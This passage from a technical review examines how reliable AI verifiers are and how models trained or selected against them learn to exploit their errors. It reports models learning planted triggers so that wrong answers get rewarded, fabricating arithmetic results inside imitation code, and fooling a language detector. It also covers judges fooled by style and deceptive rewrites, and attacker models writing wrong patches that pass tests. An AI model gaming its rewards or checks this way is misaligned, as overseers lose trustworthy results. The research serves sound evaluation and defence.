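J = a − b

because pairs that get the same verdict twice cancel out. On these pairs, J can be at most 0.377. When the researchers reversed the rubric instead and kept the answer, the verdict changed for 16.8% of one generator's answers and 32.2% of another's. The judge is a small model from 2024, and some pairs may not have been true opposites.

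Weng and colleagues also tested both kinds of edit by rewriting the safety policy that the judge had to apply while keeping the transcripts of AI agents fixed. With four small commercial models as judges, rewrites that preserved the policy's meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond self-disagreement. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped 32% to 71%, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". By these figures, verdicts changed far more often when the policy's meaning changed, although the paper describes the two responses as comparable in strength.

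More worryingly, 18% to 43% of flips came from harmless rewrites of the policy on clear cases. Clear cases made up half of the sample from the main benchmark but about 90% of the full benchmark, so their share of the flips would probably be higher in ordinary use. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no excess flips from harmless rewrites.

### Layout, wording and style

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool that runs both kinds of test. Its consistency tests change the layout, wording or length of a response. Its discrimination tests alter a response so that the right verdict changes. The researchers tried the tool on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and a Claude 4.5 model, using four benchmarks.

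The AgentHarm benchmark consists of transcripts of agents given harmful tasks. The researchers edited 16 transcripts to break the rubric and 16 to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 correctly. Claude accepted five that broke the rubric and rejected one that satisfied it, while Gemini accepted two and rejected four. A test with only one kind of edit would have made one judge look much better than the other.

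The other benchmarks cover security-related misuse (FORTRESS), harmful content (HarmBench) and student essays scored from 1 to 6 (Persuade). The table gives the average score of the four judges.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text, repeated | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Three layout changes | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
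| Right verdict reversed | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm judges' performance more than paraphrasing does. The FORTRESS results show the opposite, and on Persuade the judges scored about as badly on repeated, unedited essays as on those with a new layout. Only on HarmBench did judges score lower with layout changes than with both paraphrases and unedited text. The samples also contain only ten items per benchmark, so a judge that gets eight right has a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 94%. Because the tool compares verdicts with the expected label, a judge that was wrong about the original and stays wrong gets a low score for consistency.

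Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) report a clearer result in *Know Thy Judge*. They had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful, in three ways, as a bullet list, in the tone of a news report and as a story. The story style worsened the judging most. The HarmBench judge, a model built to recognise harmful responses, accepted 12% of the harmful originals and 36% of the harmful stories. Its accuracy fell only from 83% to 75%, because it also rejected fewer harmless responses (14% instead of 22%).

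The paper reports error rates for each style, not for individual responses, so worst-case accuracy can't be calculated exactly. The table gives an upper bound, because the share of harmful responses a judge gets right in every style can't exceed the share it gets right in the style where it misses the most. The same holds for harmless responses.

| Judge | False accepts, original | False accepts, story | Accuracy, original | Highest possible worst-case accuracy |
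|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 83% | 71% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 93% | 88% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 92% | 89% |

These were ordinary changes of style, with no attempt to deceive the judge. Eiras and colleagues also tried modifications that were meant to deceive it and left the harmful content in place. With two of these modifications, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses, accepted every response, harmful or harmless, so its J was zero.

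### Equivalent answers

Answer checkers suit this kind of test especially well because mathematics can guarantee that two answers are equal. Xin's audit applied 43 transformations to the reference answers, some preserving the meaning and some changing it, and collected 307,420 verdicts. Acceptance of equivalent rewrites ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The two worst of the four checkers are configurations of the same software library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites. A benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on a setting that papers rarely report.

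Xin traces most of the library's failures to trivial details. Both configurations accept one half written as a LaTeX fraction but reject it when a full stop or line break follows. Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the default configuration's failures, though half of the rewrites tested those details. The default configuration rejected rewritten sets about as often (37.5%) as altered whitespace or punctuation (37.2%), but the test included far fewer rewritten sets. A team whose problems often have sets as answers would have to fix both.

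The 95.2% also depends on the mix of answers. About 2,000 of the 4,990 reference answers are synthetic. Without them, the checker that had accepted 95.2% drops to 87.8%, just below another at 88.3%. The two best checkers therefore swap places, although Xin reports that removing the synthetic answers preserves the order.

### Wrong patches and mutants

When the verifier is a test suite, the change that should not matter is replacing one correct program with another. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an OpenAI audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models' results on them varied between runs. Rajan (2026) reports in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* that the tests for at least 59.4% of those 138 tasks rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the tests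 for all the other tasks are sound.

Mutation testing checks for the opposite weakness. A tool makes many small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. A surviving mutant reveals a kind of fault that the tests miss, unless the change does not affect the program's behaviour. The tester should leave these equivalent mutants out of the score, but no algorithm can recognise all of them.

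SWE-ABS used mutations, among other methods, to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Its final suite rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041).

The 28.5% success rate that Gupta and Joshi report comes from Rajan's own audit, in which a language model (the attacker) deliberately writes wrong patches. The November 2026 version lowers the rate to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks, because on three tasks the only "wrong" patches that passed were actually the correct fix. The rate also depends on the attacker and on what counts as wrong.

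| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differs from the reference | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs from the reference only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 code repositories, so the rates may not apply to the other ten.

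Mutation can also test programs that grade data instead of code. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in known ways, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows, to make 780 mutants. For 35 tasks, the grader accepted no clearly wrong output whose error exceeded the grader's stated precision, but the other five graders were too lenient. An AI agent told to look for ways past the graders finished four of those five tasks and found none. An attacker looks for shortcuts, so it can miss a tolerance that is too wide or a column that the grader never reads.

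### Equivalent proofs

Lean's kernel checks a finished proof, but tools such as Dafny and F* also rely on software to find one. They turn the claim that a program meets its specification into a logical formula and send it to an SMT solver, which searches for a proof within a time limit. If the search fails, the tool rejects the program, which may still be correct. Developers have long complained that just renaming a variable can make a working proof fail.

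Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, built a tool to measure this. Mariposa rewrites a query to the solver in three ways: it reorders the assertions, renames the symbols or changes the solver's random seed. None of these affects whether the claim is true. The tool makes 60 versions of each kind, gives the solver 60 seconds for each and records the success rate, r:

- If r is below 5%, the query is unsolvable.
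- If r is at least 95%, it is stable.
- If r is in between, it is unstable.

Mariposa uses statistical tests to choose between these categories, and the result is sometimes inconclusive. The sample size is 60 because, if the true success rate were only 95%, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the query is stable. Mariposa does not classify a query as unstable if its successful runs average 48 seconds or more, since a slightly longer time limit might fix the failures.

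Among 17,043 queries from six projects, 2.6% were unstable with the newest version of the solver Z3; in the worst project, 5.0% were. Even these low rates matter because a project needs all its proofs to succeed. Suppose a project has 1,000 queries, of which 26 are unstable, and an edit to the code reshuffles every query. If each unstable query then has an independent 10% chance of failing, the whole project verifies only about 6% of the time.

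The choice of edits affected how much instability the tool found. Dafny and F* had traditionally tested for instability by changing the random seed, much as someone might check a judge by repeating the question. In the worst project, 36.9% of the unstable queries showed up only under reordering, and 3.9% only under reseeding.

Upgrading the solver sometimes made results less stable. Between two releases of Z3, 285 queries went from stable to unstable, and Zhou and colleagues traced 192 of them to two small changes in how the solver orders parts of a formula. This fits *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, in which Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suggest that fixable engineering problems cause much of the instability. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, many of the researchers who built Mariposa later found that irrelevant facts in the queries account for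 78% of the instability.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) point out in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* that a success rate depends on the time limit. With a limit of 20 minutes, a query can look stable even if some versions take ten times as long as others. They propose dividing the standard deviation of the running times by their mean. On one random set of queries, Z3 had a success rate of about 95%, but the running times of equivalent versions varied by 22% on average. This measure works only if every version finishes, so they had to use success rates for the hardest queries.

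### Who decides that an edit is harmless?

Every flip rate depends on whether the edits really leave the right verdict unchanged. If 3% of the supposedly harmless edits change it, a perfect verifier will have a flip rate of 3%. The safest edits are those that logic guarantees to be harmless, such as Mariposa's renaming. Somebody has to read and check edits to ordinary language. Eiras and colleagues had the rewritten responses labelled again without showing the original labels, and the new labels matched in 99% to 100% of cases, so mislabelling can't explain an increase in false accepts from 12% to 36%. Three annotators compared each of Weng and colleagues' rewritten policies with the original on six points, including scope, exceptions and what the policy prescribes by default.

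Many projects leave this work to another language model. *reWordBench* (2025), which found that top reward models were brittle under small edits, acknowledges that its machine-written paraphrases are not strictly guaranteed to be equivalent to the originals. For Dev and colleagues' tool, a model generated the edits and people reviewed them. The reviewers changed nothing in three of the benchmarks, but they corrected 14 of the 16 AgentHarm transcripts that were supposed to contain a violation.

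Rajan's audit shows how unreliable model certification can be on a harder task. Language models wrote extra tests to catch wrong patches, but 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result also rejected the correct patch. A model then judged whether each test caught its target. Of its 61 positive judgments that could be checked by running the code, 31 were correct. In one round it judged seven of eight tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Labeling a patch as wrong also needs care, because when the attacker could not see the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing "wrong" patches were that fix.

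Even when rewrites are guaranteed to be equivalent, someone must still decide which ones a verifier should handle. Xin counts only the formats that each checker claims to support, so the four checkers were scored on different sets of rewrites. If all four were scored on all 31,266 rewrites, their acceptance rates would range from about 42% to 87% instead of 53.8% to 95.2%, based on the rates Xin reports for the excluded formats. The checker with the highest score would also fall behind another by a fraction of a point.

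A verifier that fails on every example of an edit may not be faulty, because the edit may be outside what it is meant to handle. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) reaches this conclusion about ordinary software, using similar tests. Under one of its rules, adding a constant to every input should leave the result unchanged. A function that adds numbers broke this rule every time, and the paper concludes that the rule doesn't apply to addition. Two of Xin's checkers rejected all 2,062 rewrites with unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3. Xin treats these as outside what the checkers claim to handle, but a teacher who gives full marks for 12/36 would call the rejections a bug.

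## What happens when a model is trained or selected to pass the verifier?

Developers often sample many candidate answers and keep one that the verifier accepts, or they train the generator with the verifier's verdict as its reward. Both methods favour whatever the verifier accepts, including the wrong answers it accepts by mistake, so an error rate that looks harmless on a fixed test can have a large effect on the result.

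### Selecting from many candidates

Suppose a generator solves a certain kind of hard problem 1% of the time, and a team samples answers until the verifier accepts one. The verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 31% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, it would accept about ten of them, and 90% of the accepted answers would be right.

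A test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers would barely separate these two verifiers, because their accuracies on it would be 94% and 95%. If the test contained 100 wrong answers, the looser verifier would accept about two of them and the stricter one probably none.

More sampling can't raise accuracy above 31% or 90%. As *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) explains, the accuracy of resampling until something passes converges to the verifier's precision. A trial with few candidates wouldn't reveal the difference either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that draws N candidates, submits a random one of those that pass, and fails if none pass. If s is the chance that a candidate passes, then for a single problem

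chance of success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

| Candidates drawn | Success with 2% false accepts | Success with 0.1% false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 8% | 9% |
| 100 | 30% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 90% |

With ten candidates, the system usually fails because no candidate passes, so false accepts hardly matter. With 100, the looser verifier has almost reached its limit.

Dorner et al. derive the limit for verifiers that give scores. A team can make such a verifier stricter by raising its threshold, which moves it along the ROC curve towards the corner where almost no wrong answers pass. Let m be the slope of the curve in that corner. It measures how many times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. If the generator is right with probability π, accuracy approaches

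mπ / (mπ + 1 − π)

as the number of samples grows. The two verifiers in the example have slopes of 0.9/0.02 = 45 and 0.9/0.001 = 900, which give the same 31% and 90%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

Best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N candidates, has the same limit. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy by π(1 − π)(2 × AUC − 1), which is π(1 − π)J for a yes-or-no verdict, so J and AUC predict the benefit of a second candidate. Without further assumptions about the verifier, whatever the results up to a given number of candidates, accuracy could still approach 0% or 100% as N grows. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-32B did equally well as verifiers of school maths answers when there were few samples, and their performance differed only with more.

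Training is closely related to selection. Suppose a developer rewards the generator for passing and penalises it for moving away from the original model. Dorner et al. prove that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy approaches the original model with its rejected outputs filtered out. With the looser verifier in the example, this filtered model would be right 31% of the time. But if there is no penalty, every policy that always passes earns the same reward, and real training can end at one that is far worse than the filtered model.

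### Random errors mostly slow learning

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to each problem. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let a and b be the verifier's false-accept and false-reject rates. If errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, then

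expected reward = a + (1 − a − b)c = a + Jc

If a share c̄ of the group's answers are correct, the group's average expected reward is a + Jc̄. Subtracting it gives the expected advantage, which tells training how strongly to favour the answer:

expected advantage = J(c − c̄)

The constant a cancels, leaving the error-free signal multiplied by J. If the verifier rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong answers, J is 0.6. On average, training still moves in the right direction, but the signal is 60% as strong.

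GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which, as Gupta and Joshi point out, further changes the signal. In a large group with half of the answers right, the standard deviation is 0.5 with or without the errors, so the signal is still multiplied by 0.6. Random errors weaken the signal more on hard problems. With only 10% of the answers right, they raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.44, and the signal falls to 41% of its error-free size.

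*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small model on school maths with some of the rewards randomly reversed. After 60 steps, the model scored 51.6% on validation problems with 10% of rewards reversed (J = 0.8) and 51.7% with exact rewards. Two runs with 30% reversed (J = 0.4) scored 48.1% and 50.1%.

However, J doesn't fully determine the outcome. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), four points less than with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was higher, at 0.4. Studies also disagree on which kind of random error does more damage at equal J. Rad and colleagues found that false accepts did. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, where OLMo3-7B finished at 87.4%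 with a 50% false-accept rate and 80.0% with a 50% false-reject rate.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The derivation treats a and b as constants. This is reasonable for random errors, because nothing the model writes can make them more likely. But with a verifier like the phrase verifier described earlier, the model can learn to produce the feature that gets wrong answers accepted, so the value of a rises during training.

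In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, Egashira and colleagues planted errors of this kind in an exact checker for sums of three to six decimal numbers. Before training, a small Qwen model got 20.6% of the sums right. After training with "python" as the trigger, it got almost none right, because it wrote imitation code and made up the result instead of just adding the word to its usual solutions. The share of problems on which at least one of its 16 attempts was right fell from 86% to 4%. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct working and added the word at the start, so it still improved, though less than with the exact checker.

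To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that an exact checker would have given to all outputs containing the trigger. A negative value means the trigger tends to appear in worse-than-average answers. They then trained OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. The table shows four of the phrases.

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
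|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

When a common phrase is associated with bad answers, training reinforces those answers along with the phrase, which leads to collapse. A rare phrase associated with bad answers tends to disappear before the model learns to exploit it. Phrases associated with good answers spread whether they are common or rare. Accuracy then levels off because almost every answer passes and the reward no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

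The initial false-accept rate does not reliably predict these outcomes. "Add the first" was the rarest of the four phrases, but it did more damage than "let me verify". In another test, a checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer false accepts at the start than a checker that accepted them on both sides, but training with the one-sided checker ended worse.

The first row also shows that training can be much worse than filtering. The trained model was right 2% of the time. The untrained model was right at least 16% of the time and used the phrase in 12.8% of its outputs, so more than half of its answers that passed this verifier would have been right.

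A trigger has to work reliably to be worth exploiting. The model ignored the trigger "python" when it worked only half the time. When it worked 80% of the time, the Qwen model started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. If the trigger always works, a wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one, and the model can settle on whichever is easier to produce.

Predictable false rejects did much less harm, because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false-reject rate started near 100% and J near zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the program that detected the language. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can't always avoid false rejects, though. If the verifier rejected every answer on some topic, for example, the model would have nothing to learn from on that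 topic.

Models also find triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of outputs became the same stock opening, which the language-model judge tended to approve. In another study, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A judge that fails this way may have looked accurate on ordinary answers, a problem covered in the next section.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

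Real test suites also accept wrong programs predictably, since a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether this harms training, using 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, which has about three tests per task. One group of models were rewarded for passing these tests, and an otherwise identical group for passing a different set of about 105 tests per task. Before training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set.

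The group with the leaky tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training. But on new tasks, scored with the larger test sets, it was only 0.2 points behind, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the difference. False accepts made up about the same share of rewarded programs at the end of training as at the start. In two other model families, 800-step runs showed no growth in that share either, though one was too noisy to rule out a modest rise.

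Zhang also checked the 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test set, and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests or disagreements over what the task required. The weak tests did therefore reward wrong programs, but the models didn't learn to exploit this. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) offers a theory that may explain the contrast with the planted triggers. It examines how the share of accepted outputs that are wrong changes during idealised training with a fixed verifier. That share can grow only if the updates that favour accepted wrong outputs differ from those that favour correct ones. A model can write imitation code without getting better at arithmetic, so in that case the two kinds of update differ a lot. Zhang's wrong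 programs, by contrast, were genuine attempts that had much in common with the right ones. When the updates differ, growth can reinforce itself, because a larger share of wrong outputs contributes more to the next update.

Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training improved them by less than three points on new tasks from the same benchmark, so the leak had only a small gain to reduce. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a quarter of that gain. Zhang claims the result only for short training of small models on short programs.

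*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches an even more reassuring conclusion from training with 12 verifiers of varying quality, but includes no dedicated test for reward hacking. In its runs on one benchmark, PRBench, responses grew towards the 5,000-token limit with every verifier, and by the end of training the limit cut off 35% to 96% of them. The paper acknowledges that its results don't show whether the longer answers were useful elaboration or a way of getting higher scores.

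### Measuring how far the scores part

Several measurements can show whether a model is improving at the task or only at passing:

- The proxy-gold gap is the verifier's average score minus a more trusted score on the same outputs. A team can plot it against the training step or the number of candidates.
- The false-accept rate on current outputs is the usual rate, estimated again at each checkpoint from what the model writes at that point.
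- The parting step is the point in training at which the trusted score stops rising while the verifier's score continues to rise.
- Agreement with outside judges is the correlation between the verifier's scores and those of independent judges on current outputs.
- The strict-lenient gap is the share of outputs that a lenient verifier accepts minus the share that a strict one accepts.

For yes-or-no verdicts, if a fraction g of the outputs are right, the proxy-gold gap equals

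(1 − g)a − gb

False rejects can cancel false accepts, as with the anchor scores earlier, so a verifier can be inaccurate even when the gap is zero. In Zhang's case, leaky tests produced a gap that was present from the first step and did little harm, so a growing gap is more worrying than a steady one.

The false-accept rate can also be a misleading guide to a model's accuracy. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker for one step in every ten, models with triggers like "Certainly" reached nearly normal accuracy. But the false-accept rate of the checker used in the other steps still rose to 100% in most cases, because the models used the trigger in both right and wrong answers. With the trigger "python", an exact check every ten steps only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required an exact check every other step.

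Gupta and Joshi list a parting step of about 250 for a logic checker and 450 for a fine-tuned judge, but the tasks were too different to compare the numbers. The trusted score is noisy, so a team needs to decide before the run how large and lasting a fall must be to count as a decline. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, planned to count a decline if the final score was below the highest of 13 earlier measurements. They later realised that this rule finds a decline even in a curve that is still rising, because the highest of 13 noisy measurements is usually an overestimate.

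### When more pressure makes outputs worse

The best-known curves of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. As they optimised outputs against a fixed reward model, the reward model's score kept rising, while the trusted "gold" score rose and then fell.

Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced this pattern with best-of-N selection on a small programming puzzle. A learned verifier scored programs by their surface features, and the gold score, from 0 to 1, came from running them. A random program had an average gold score of 0.08, and the best of 2,048 had 0.83. The gold score of the learned verifier's picks rose up to about 512 candidates, then fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the scores the verifier gave them kept rising.

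The gold score does not always fall. In a repeat with about ten billion possible programs, it levelled off with the same kind of verifier and was still rising at 4,096 candidates with a stronger one. But as candidates were added, the ratio of the gold score of the stronger verifier's picks to that of a perfect selector's picks fell from 0.94 to 0.59.

Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the measurement with language-model judges that read MBPP programs without running them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the ratio fell from 0.84 with two candidates to 0.73 with 32. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.86 to 0.82, which could be due to chance. Half of the problems were unusable because every candidate got the same gold score, so these results come from the harder half.

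Noise in the verifier's scores isn't enough to make more candidates harmful. Suppose the verifier's scores and the gold scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and measure both in standard deviations from the mean. The expected gold score of the best-of-N pick is then

ρ × (expected highest verifier score among N)

With a positive ρ, the expected quality of the selected output keeps rising as N grows, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. More candidates can make the result worse only if the top-scoring candidates are worse than those scoring slightly lower. For answers that are either right or wrong, Dorner et al. prove that best-of-N accuracy can fall only if the ROC curve is not concave, which happens when some range of high scores contains a smaller share of right answers than a lower range. A team can check for this by grading a sample of outputs from each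 range.

Training can put much more pressure on a verifier than picking from a few dozen candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP for 400 steps with four sources of reward. The first was a simple reward model that stayed frozen. The second and third started as the same reward model but were refitted every 25 steps on 10% of the latest outputs, labeled by a language-model judge in one case and by running the tests in the other. The fourth was the test result itself.

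| Source of reward | Final reward | Final score on the tests | Best test score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Refitted on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The model trained with the frozen reward ended with the highest reward and the worst code, in answers only about 17 tokens long. Its test score fell 90% from its peak, but that overstates the damage done by the reward model, because the model rewarded by the tests themselves also finished a third below its peak. The final scores are a fairer comparison, and the difference is still very large, with 0.063 for the frozen reward and 0.460 for the tests. These results come from one run per reward.

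Refitting also showed how far off the reward model had been on the latest outputs. Over 15 refits, the rank correlation between this error and the proxy-gold gap was only 0.06, so the error did not work as the warning sign Reddy M and Karmakar had expected. A team that refits its verifier still has to measure the gap directly.

### Frozen verifiers go stale

Freezing a verifier prevents instrument drift, but it doesn't keep the verifier reliable on new outputs. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied image generators with a built-in component that can judge how well an image fits its prompt, and used its score as the training reward. In one version the scorer was frozen, while in the other it shared weights with the generator, so every training step also changed the scorer. A panel of three separate scoring models, not used in this training, also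 judged the images.

In both versions, the scorer's ratings rose while the panel's fell. The images still looked coherent but matched their prompts less well. Scores on GenEval, a benchmark that measures this match, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen scorer and 9.4 with the shared one.

Chen and Pan also had both scorers repeatedly rate a fixed anchor set of paired good and bad outputs. The shared scorer's AUC on these pairs ended at 0.630, while the frozen scorer's stayed at 0.812. The anchors therefore revealed instrument drift in the shared scorer, but they couldn't show that the frozen scorer was failing on the generator's new images.

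Agreement on current outputs did show the decline. The rank correlation between the frozen scorer and the panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point. A correlation can also fall because the outputs have become more alike in quality, but the images remained diverse, and the GenEval loss is separate evidence of a real decline.

One response is to update the verifier periodically, which Chen and Pan did over five rounds of 2,000 training steps. At the end of each round, the scorer labelled the generator's latest images, and they retrained it on those labels and froze it again. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each update and then decayed, and the peaks fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth. The scorer was learning from its own labels, which contained the mistakes that the generator had learned to exploit.

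Labels from outside the loop worked better, as they did for Reddy M and Karmakar. In Chen and Pan's repair, the panel scores one output in 16 and the built-in scorer handles the rest. On two benchmarks and with two generators, this beat a method in which outside judges scored every output. The repair also changes the reward in other ways, so the improvement can't be credited to the panel's labels alone. Once a panel takes part in training, the generator can learn to exploit the panel's mistakes too, so a team needs another outside measure, such as the benchmarks used here.

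### What the training record can reveal

Trusted labels are expensive, so teams also look for warning signs that don't require them, such as the strict-lenient gap. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) told small models to put their final answers in a box. If there was no box, their usual verifier checked the last number in the response. During training, the models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A strict verifier that accepted only boxed answers prevented this drift without lowering accuracy.

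Running both verifiers on the same outputs reveals such a change without new human labels. But an unboxed answer can be correct, so the gap in this case measures a change of format, not a loss of ability. The comparison also misses any wrong answer that both verifiers accept.

Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from the training record alone whether accepted answers are right. They compare two standards of correctness, one under which every answer the verifier accepts is right and another under which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so training runs identically and leaves the same record. A monitor that uses only this record will therefore raise an alarm equally often whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the record, including a penalty for moving too far from the original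 model, can guarantee fewer false accepts without also reducing correct answers.

Checking whether accepted answers are right, known as auditing, adds the missing information. When Moya and colleagues trained a language model with a faulty verifier, the model's reward rose while its correctness fell. A correction based on audits of some responses reversed the trend.

The proof assumes that the monitor's only information about correctness is that the verifier never rejects a right answer. Teams usually know more. They can tell without an audit that an empty response isn't a solution, or that something has gone wrong when 94% of the outputs are the same stock opening. But they need an audit to catch wrong answers that look like real attempts, such as the faulty programs in Zhang's experiment.

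## Is a more accurate verifier also a more robust one?

If accuracy predicted the results of robustness tests, teams could skip those tests, which take time and money. They could measure accuracy on a good labelled sample, choose the verifier with the highest score, and expect it to be the most robust to new inputs, harmless edits and training. Research on image classifiers once strongly supported this idea.

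### The trend in image classification

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on new images from the source it was trained on (x) and on images from a different source (y). Then they fitted a line:

Φ⁻¹(y) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(x)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, where raw accuracy has little room to rise.

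For 219 models tested on a re-collected version of the ImageNet benchmark, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the converted scores (an R² of 0.996). For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) had already used such a trend to define effective robustness, a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy the trend predicts. If a is −0.5 and b is 1, the line predicts 78% on shifted data for a model with 90% ordinary accuracy, and 87% for a model with 95%. If the models actually score 82% and 85%, their effective robustness is +4 and −2 points, but the second model is still more accurate on the shifted data. The paper therefore also defines relative robustness, the change an intervention causes in accuracy on shifted data, and says a useful intervention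 should improve both.

If every verifier lay exactly on such a line, effective robustness would always be zero and a separate test would add nothing. But even image classifiers don't always follow it. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on tumour slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% on slides from a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the trend, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. In these image studies, nobody picked the new images because a model had misjudged them, whereas training a generator favours outputs that its verifier wrongly accepts.

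### Does the line hold for verifiers?

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scored 29 verifiers on two human-labelled sets, in which the verifier compares a response with a reference answer. The standard set has 2,000 responses, half of them right. The hard set has 1,000 responses on which five of the 29 verifiers, all strong language models, had split three to two. At most three of those five could be right about any hard item, which limits their average on that set to about 60%, so a fair comparison has to leave them out.

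Fitting the probit line to the other 24 verifiers gives an R² of about 0.66. Among the 15 that scored at least 90% on the standard set, R² is about zero. Standard accuracy helps identify poor verifiers but doesn't help choose among the good ones. For example, GPT-4o scored 93.2% on the standard set and 72.6% on the hard one, while CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained for this task, scored 92.6% and 87.9%.

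Some of that difference may come from strictness rather than robustness. In the hard set, 70.9% of the responses are wrong, so a program that rejected everything would score about the same as several large models. The rule-based checker Math-Verify did better on the hard set than on the standard one (76.0% against 67.0%). Separate false-accept and false-reject rates would show how much of the difference comes from strictness.

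### Accuracy and bias in judges

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, split a judge's reliability into four parts and measured each one separately:

- Validity is agreement with human labels.
- Bias robustness is how rarely the verdict changes when someone swaps the order of two responses or pads one with empty text.
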